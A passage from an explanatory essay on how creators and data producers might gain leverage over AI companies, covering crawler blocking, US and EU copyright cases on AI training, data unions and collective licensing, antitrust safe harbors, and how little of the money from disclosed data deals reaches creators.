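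Blocking also affects researchers and archivists, whom the sites may not have objected to. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. Among sites that excluded any of the organizations Longpre and colleagues tracked, 83 percent excluded Common Crawl and 32 percent excluded the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. Some sites banned every crawler because listing them individually was too much work.

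Small developers often depend on Common Crawl, while large companies can run their own crawlers and pay publishers for access. Site owners often forget to block crawlers from lesser-known companies, which partly offsets this disadvantage. But a newcomer that respects the rules and can't afford a license will probably have less data than an established company that collected the same pages years ago. If so, mass blocking works against conscious data contribution, which was supposed to help newcomers. Longpre and colleagues propose letting site owners specify permitted uses, such as search or noncommercial AI, so that they can refuse a company without refusing researchers.

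### What American courts have decided

American copyright law gives an opt-out signal no special status. Courts decide whether training is *fair use*, an exception that allows some copying without permission, based partly on its effect on the market for the original work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, so later plaintiffs with better evidence could still win.

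In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was legal but that the company had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge who approved the settlement rejected complaints that the sum was too small.

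This case is the clearest success so far for the legal action that Vincent and Li recommended. Three authors brought it as a class action, so it covered the other eligible authors and publishers unless they opted out. That avoided the recruitment problem that makes data strikes so difficult. But the payment was for piracy, and it doesn't establish that a company must ask permission before training on a book it has bought. It also gives nothing to people whose blogs or fan fiction a crawler copied from the open web, and it doesn't give the authors the continuing influence over data use that Li asked for.

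Rightholders won again on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that the defunct startup Ross Intelligence had infringed the publisher Thomson Reuters' copyright. Ross had used material derived from the short case summaries in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to develop a competing search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

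It is unclear how far the decision will extend. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases soon. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group for rightsholders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) instead calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Creators evidently do not all want the same thing, which makes them harder to organize.

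### The European opt-out

The European Union has gone further toward the regulation Li wanted, because its opt-out has legal force. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations, but creators who do nothing are still treated as having agreed.

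Nobody has settled what counts as a valid reservation. Lawenda reports that German law requires a machine-readable form for online works, while Slovak law doesn't specify a form. A court in Amsterdam ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. If other courts agree, many opt-outs could be invalid, since between 20 and 42 percent of the sites in Lawenda's study that block crawlers by name block only one operator's crawlers. The European Commission consulted on acceptable formats in the winter of 2025–26 but had not published a list by October 2026.

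A German case may answer part of the question. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and lost. A Hamburg court remarked in 2024 that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since computers can now interpret it. In December 2025, the appeals court in Hamburg called this disputed. But it treated a reservation of rights by Kneschke's picture agency as his own, so a contributor can sometimes rely on a site's refusal. Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the court will rule on December 17.

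The EU's highest court is considering its first generative AI case, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He nevertheless discussed them in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) and concluded that training involves copying. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he considers this copying generally permitted under Article 4 if the developer has lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to.

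Szpunar was more sympathetic to publishers about chatbots that retrieve articles to answer a user's question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised that this can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. If the judges agree, news publishers will have a stronger position over current articles, which a company can't get from an old archive. But the right belongs to press publishers, so it wouldn't help the fan fiction writers in Li's op-ed.

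## Bargaining as a group: data unions and collective licensing

The fan fiction writers need somebody to negotiate for them, because an AI company has little reason to answer a letter from one of them. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that getting consent from each person who contributed to a large dataset may be impossible, so a representative should decide which uses to allow. They mentioned cooperatives, trusts and other intermediaries without choosing among them.

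### Unions, cooperatives and trusts

A *data union* negotiates the terms of data use for its members, much as a labor union negotiates wages. It doesn't have to hold any data, because members can leave their posts where they are and agree to license or withhold them together. A *data cooperative* belongs to its members, who usually pool their data and elect its leaders. In a *data trust*, a trustee manages data for other people and has a duty to act in their interest, whether or not they have a vote.

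Writers on the subject often blur these lines. The *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020), from the California Data Dividends Working Group, which Li belonged to, describes cooperatives as "union-like entities" with a duty to their members. The group used "public data trusts" differently, to mean state bodies that would organize government data and encourage companies to contribute some of theirs. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) also presents cooperatives as intermediaries bound to act for their members. An illustrator deciding whether to join one would do better to ignore the name and check whether she can vote out the negotiators and withdraw her pictures.

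Besides a representative, Li and her co-authors want data producers to have a share of revenue and a way to give companies feedback. They compare this feedback channel to the shareholder meetings that public companies must hold, and suggest that governments make it compulsory. The comparison overstates the influence data producers would have, because shareholders elect directors, whereas companies would only have to ask data producers for their views. In Li's framework, such a meeting gives people no power-over unless they can also withhold something. Their 2023 example of revenue sharing was Shutterstock, which had promised to compensate artists when it began planning to sell AI-generated images. Li and her co-authors called this a kind of "back pay", though the details were unclear.

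### A dividend for everyone, and licenses with conditions

Li had earlier worked on a plan that did not require people to join a group. In 2019 Gavin Newsom, then governor of California, proposed a "data dividend" to share the wealth that companies make from personal data. Yakov Feygin, Li and five others responded in 2021 with *A Data Dividend that Works*, a white paper from the Berggruen Institute. They proposed taxing the companies that depend most on user data and spending the money on public goods such as education and broadband. A new state board would study the data economy and could later help set up cooperatives.

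The working group didn't want to pay people for their individual records. "We must think in terms of 'our data,' not 'my data,'" Li said in the Berggruen Institute's press release, because one person's data is useful mainly in combination with other people's. In its 2020 draft, the group also worried that a market in personal data would be unfair because it would push poor people to sell their privacy to make ends meet. A tax that funds schools avoids this and also solves the free-rider problem, since everyone benefits whether or not they organized. But it doesn't change how companies use the data, so it does little for someone who objects to what a model does.

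Licenses can deal with that objection. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), with Li as the last of eight authors, proposed that people who release AI systems set legally enforceable conditions on how others may use them. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licenses by the end of 2023. They wanted the wording standardized because so many variants could confuse users.

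Contractor and colleagues hoped that people who create data would also write conditions on use, but in the best-known cases the developers wrote them. The artists whose pictures helped train Stable Diffusion, for example, had no part in setting the terms of its behavioral license. The licenses show that developers will accept the idea of conditions on use, but artists still need enough bargaining power to impose their own.

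### Why information loses its price

Vincent, Prewitt and Li make the fullest case for such power in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

They begin with a familiar problem in economics. A newspaper may spend months on an investigation, but another copy of the article costs almost nothing to produce. Competition pushes prices toward the cost of one more copy, so in a fully competitive market the newspaper could not recover the cost of the investigation.

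People have still produced information because obstacles kept that market from working perfectly. Copyright and patents give producers a temporary monopoly. Companies keep secrets, or dominate an industry so thoroughly that they profit from their own research. Governments pay for science. Information can also be hard to understand, so a competitor who obtains a long technical report still has to work out which parts matter.

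AI removes much of that difficulty. It also weakens copyright in practice, because a model can extract the facts and ideas in a text, which copyright doesn't protect, and express them in new words. Society therefore gets more value from information, while the producer's share shrinks. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect producers to respond by publishing less and keeping more secret. Volunteers may also stop contributing if they come to think their work mainly enriches private companies.

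The paper's next and boldest claim is that if everyone can analyze all public information, the advantage goes to whoever has the money to act on it. Investors would then do best by combining their capital and handing control to a few decision-makers, human or AI. The paper calls the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most of the financial and informational power.

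This step needs more support than they give it. They acknowledge that it has been an open question when large pools of capital outperform small ones, then argue that AI will probably settle it in favor of the large ones. But cheap analysis also helps small firms that can't afford analysts. The prediction is more convincing in industries where acting on an idea is expensive, such as drug development, than in those where a few people can start selling within a month.

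Collective bargaining is supposed to interrupt this process. The authors say that information is currently either under one party's private control or public, where the richest can exploit it best. They propose a third arrangement, in which trusted representatives of many producers hold the information and release it gradually on negotiated terms. These terms could cover payment, reporting and permitted uses.

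### Why they call it a safety issue

Vincent, Prewitt and Li connect this to AI safety in two main ways. One is a selection effect. In a race to accumulate capital, an actor that stops to consider safety falls behind, so the dominant actor will probably be one that didn't stop. Spreading market power more widely would make that outcome less likely. This argument depends on the idea of a capital singularity and shares its weaknesses.

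The other is more practical and doesn't depend on the singularity. To find out whether a model is safe, an auditor needs test material that the model hasn't learned from. If the leading developers have all the data, outside auditors are left with nothing to test with. A medical association that withheld some case records could use them to check a diagnostic model before its members relied on it.

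The authors make six recommendations, each for a different group:

- People in information-producing industries and communities should form joint ventures that pool data, negotiate licenses and block the routes by which companies could train without negotiating.
- Competition regulators should state that such ventures don't violate antitrust law.
- Machine learning researchers should develop better ways to measure how much particular data contributes to a model.
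- Designers should build tools that let people see and control how others use their data.
- AI safety advocates should give the agenda money and support.
- Large technology companies should accept bargaining, partly because they need customers who can still afford to pay them.

The last is the least likely to happen voluntarily, since each company would prefer that its competitors paid.

### Ten data holders and one buyer

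To see what a group could gain, suppose ten people hold equal amounts of data and a buyer's system follows the illustrative curve used earlier for data strikes, performance = (share of data)^0.14. Full performance is worth 100 to the buyer.

| Portions of data the buyer has | Value of the system | Loss from full performance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 98.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 91 | 9 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
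| 1 | 72 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

If one holder refuses, the buyer loses about 1.5, so it won't pay that person more than that. Ten separate deals bring in about 15. If all ten refuse together, the buyer loses 100. The holders won't get the whole 100, because the buyer would then have no reason to sign, but even a third of it is more than twice what they would earn separately.

Now suppose the buyer can replace one of the ten portions with free material from elsewhere. It then loses 28 instead of 100 if the sellers jointly refuse, and only 9 if it can replace five portions. Sellers who bargain separately do even worse, because the buyer can replace any one of them for free and so doesn't need to pay any of them. The group still gains by bargaining together, but over a much smaller sum.

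The same curve gives members a strong reason to sell on their own. If the other nine refuse, the first member to sell is worth up to 72 to the buyer, but an equal share of the full 100 is only 10. Such a group needs binding contracts or a good deal of loyalty.

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic version in which creators also decide how hard to work. One AI company first sets the price it will pay per unit of each creator's effort. For a highly original creator, suppose effort *h* has value *h* and cost *h*²/2. The net benefit to society, *h* − *h*²/2, is greatest at *h* = 1. But the creator works only up to the point where *h* equals the price, so the company pays *h* × *h*. Its profit, *h* − *h*², is greatest at *h* = ½, which is half the effort that would be best for society.

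Creators whose work resembles everyone else's come closer to the ideal, reaching about 79 percent of it in a large market of similar people. The socially ideal amount of extra effort is lower for them because their contributions overlap. Dai and colleagues call original creators' larger shortfall an "originality penalty". It complicates Li's claim that people who are hard to replace have more power, since scarcity doesn't protect a creator when the buyer alone sets the price.

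In Dai and colleagues' model, an intermediary that bargains for all the creators and pays them according to what each adds removes both problems. This supports collective bargaining, though they assume that the intermediary knows everything relevant and serves its members faithfully. In *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, Ai et al. (2026) find that intermediaries can leave both the AI platform and society worse off in their model, because large contracts signed in advance distort what creators produce. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ai et al. include labeling companies and newspapers as well as anything resembling a union, and an intermediary's effect depends on its contracts and whom it works for.

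### Keeping the group together

*Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, which Vincent wrote without Li for the Data Leverage Newsletter, describes how releasing free work can undercut a group's negotiations. In its example, some writers form a collective and open negotiations, and then a research group releases a large set of free textbooks on the same subjects. The price of the writers' work could fall to zero. Vincent calls this "accidental scabbing" because the researchers meant no harm and may not have known about the negotiations.

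Vincent doesn't want to protect the writers by discouraging free releases, and suggests that any rules that would make Wikipedia non-compliant are probably bad. He proposes a public list of what is already free for training, so that people don't spend money producing data that duplicates it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li also suggest that intermediaries might share material under open licenses that exclude only market leaders. Small developers and readers would lose nothing, and the richest companies would have to negotiate. These measures limit the damage to open knowledge, but once a good free substitute exists, they don't restore the price the writers could charge before.

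Leaks are a related problem. Once a company has a copy of the data, a group can't easily get it back, and a competitor may train on the outputs of a licensed model without paying anyone. Vincent therefore recommends selling a continuing supply that the group can cut off. This suits journalists and doctors, who produce something new every week, better than novelists with a backlist.

Members must also agree on how to divide the money. A common method, *leave-one-out*, pays each person what the system would lose without them. Another, the *Shapley value*, pays each person the average of what they would add across every order in which the members could have joined. In the example above, the first method gives each holder 1.5 and the second gives each 10, so the choice matters a lot even when all ten are identical. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*,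 conclude that both methods set payments poorly, judged by whether they compensate people for the costs of collecting and sharing their data.

Measuring anyone's contribution to a commercial model is harder still, because companies don't disclose what they trained on. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call tracing outputs back to data "largely unsolved". But a data union doesn't need an exact figure for every blog post, just as a labor union doesn't calculate what each worker adds to a car. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), from RadicalxChange, where Prewitt works, cites a proposal by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez to use rough estimates. Developers already know the proportions in which they mix kinds of data and how performance improves with more of it. That is enough to divide money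 between, say, news and computer code, but outsiders would still need the developers to reveal those numbers.

It is harder to know whether the representatives will deserve their members' trust. Wührl and colleagues point out that creators want different things even within one field. Some travel bloggers want money, while others want credit or readers, so a negotiator who wins a large payment may have given up the credit that some members wanted. A duty to act in members' interests helps only if the members can agree on what those are. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that collective bodies become less trustworthy as they grow, which is a problem because their power comes from size. Vincent admits that nobody yet knows how big a collective should be.

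### Antitrust law and the alternatives

Competing sellers who agree on a price can look like an illegal cartel, even if they are freelance writers bargaining with one of the richest companies in the world. Vincent, Prewitt and Li think this may be the most basic obstacle to group bargaining, because people won't organize if they fear a lawsuit. They therefore ask for a *safe harbor*, a rule stating that certain kinds of joint bargaining are legal.

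One precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let American farmers sell through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law. RadicalxChange argues that creators, like those farmers, are many small sellers facing a few large buyers. Its proposed safe harbor would also send the parties to binding arbitration if talks failed. A similar bill for news publishers has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but has never reached a full Senate vote.

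In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies together "without incurring antitrust liability". RadicalxChange treats this as an endorsement, but the framework offers less than RadicalxChange wants. It doesn't mention arbitration, and it asks Congress not to address whether companies need a license. Under such a law, a group could ask for payment, but a company that believed its training was fair use could refuse to pay.

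By June, a bill on independent musicians' negotiations with AI and streaming companies was before Congress with the Recording Academy's support, according to *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers* (Houghton, 2026). In late November, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still described federal policy on AI and copyright as unclear.

An exemption could also give producers too much power. In a footnote, Vincent, Prewitt and Li concede that organized producers might form a "labor cartel", which would also be unhealthy for markets. A body that controlled nearly all the usable recordings of a minority language could overcharge a small translation company as easily as a giant one. The farm precedent doesn't settle how to prevent this. One way would be to limit the exemption to negotiations with dominant buyers, which would fit Vincent,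 Prewitt and Li's idea of open licenses that exclude only market leaders.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li disagree with people who would rather have governments regulate AI directly. They argue that AI companies have too much political influence, that regulation is slow, and that countries find it hard to coordinate. These are fair points, but their own plan depends on regulators or legislators granting a safe harbor, which the same companies could oppose. They also doubt others' hope that freely available models will spread power without any bargaining, because the best closed models may stay ahead and it takes capital to profit from open ones.

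Licensing itself could strengthen the dominant companies, according to Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that private deals give these companies better data, discourage lawsuits, and keep disputes away from courts and regulators. Reddit's agreements also committed it to using Google's cloud services. A collective license available to every developer on published terms would avoid some of these problems, but a price trivial for Google could still keep a newcomer out.

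### Who gets paid

So far, most of the money has gone to companies that collect other people's work. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) compiled 73 publicly known data deals, with disclosed payments totaling $677.3 million. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and only one of those six had a public figure, $2,500.

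Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' documented royalties round to zero. The actual amount could be higher, because 57 of the deals didn't disclose an amount and some creators may have received money that nobody announced. A salaried reporter may also benefit indirectly if a deal keeps the newspaper in business. But these possibilities probably don't explain the whole pattern. Reddit had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote the posts got nothing. The contracts ran for two to three years, as reported by Quartz (2026), so their annual value was 20 to 30 times the $3.4 million a year that Li estimated the moderators' work was worth. Reddit's chief executive had argued that the site's data shouldn't go to the world's largest companies for free, and Li makes a similar argument on behalf of the people who wrote it.

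In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) found a higher share of deals that pay creators, 7 of 24, but they counted only major deals. The publisher HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 each and split the fee equally with the authors. Independent musicians received between €0.30 and €2 a track. People with scarce expertise did better. Companies such as Mercor pay specialists by the hour to produce new training data, which fits Vincent's expectation that leverage will move toward specialist knowledge.

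The most useful case for Li's argument is the French newspaper *Le Monde*, whose journalists get 25 percent of the revenue from its AI deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit the journalists' union. It was an ordinary labor union with an employer to bargain with, so it didn't have to recruit strangers or work out what each article was worth to a model. The union seems to have won a share of the publisher's income, but not a say in what the AI company does. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data unions in the newer sense, which would bargain for people without a common employer, "nascent."

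ASCAP and BMI have long licensed music on behalf of many songwriters at once, so collective licensing is at least manageable to administer. Dai and colleagues caution that such bodies mainly save buyers and sellers the trouble of negotiating individually, whereas creators facing AI companies also need to counter the buyer's power over prices. Creators also lack a right over AI training as settled as songwriters' right to be paid when somebody performs their songs. This may explain why a single lawsuit over pirated books produced $1.5 billion, more than twice the combined disclosed value of all the deals that Jia and colleagues found.

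In 2021, a memo circulated among Anthropic's leaders that proposed giving data producers a stake in the profits of the models they helped to train. The memo became public through that lawsuit. According to RadicalxChange, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the margin that things might eventually settle into such an arrangement, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". Five years later, no AI company had adopted it. RadicalxChange says this is because no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free, so contributors would have to bargain with all the major developers at once.
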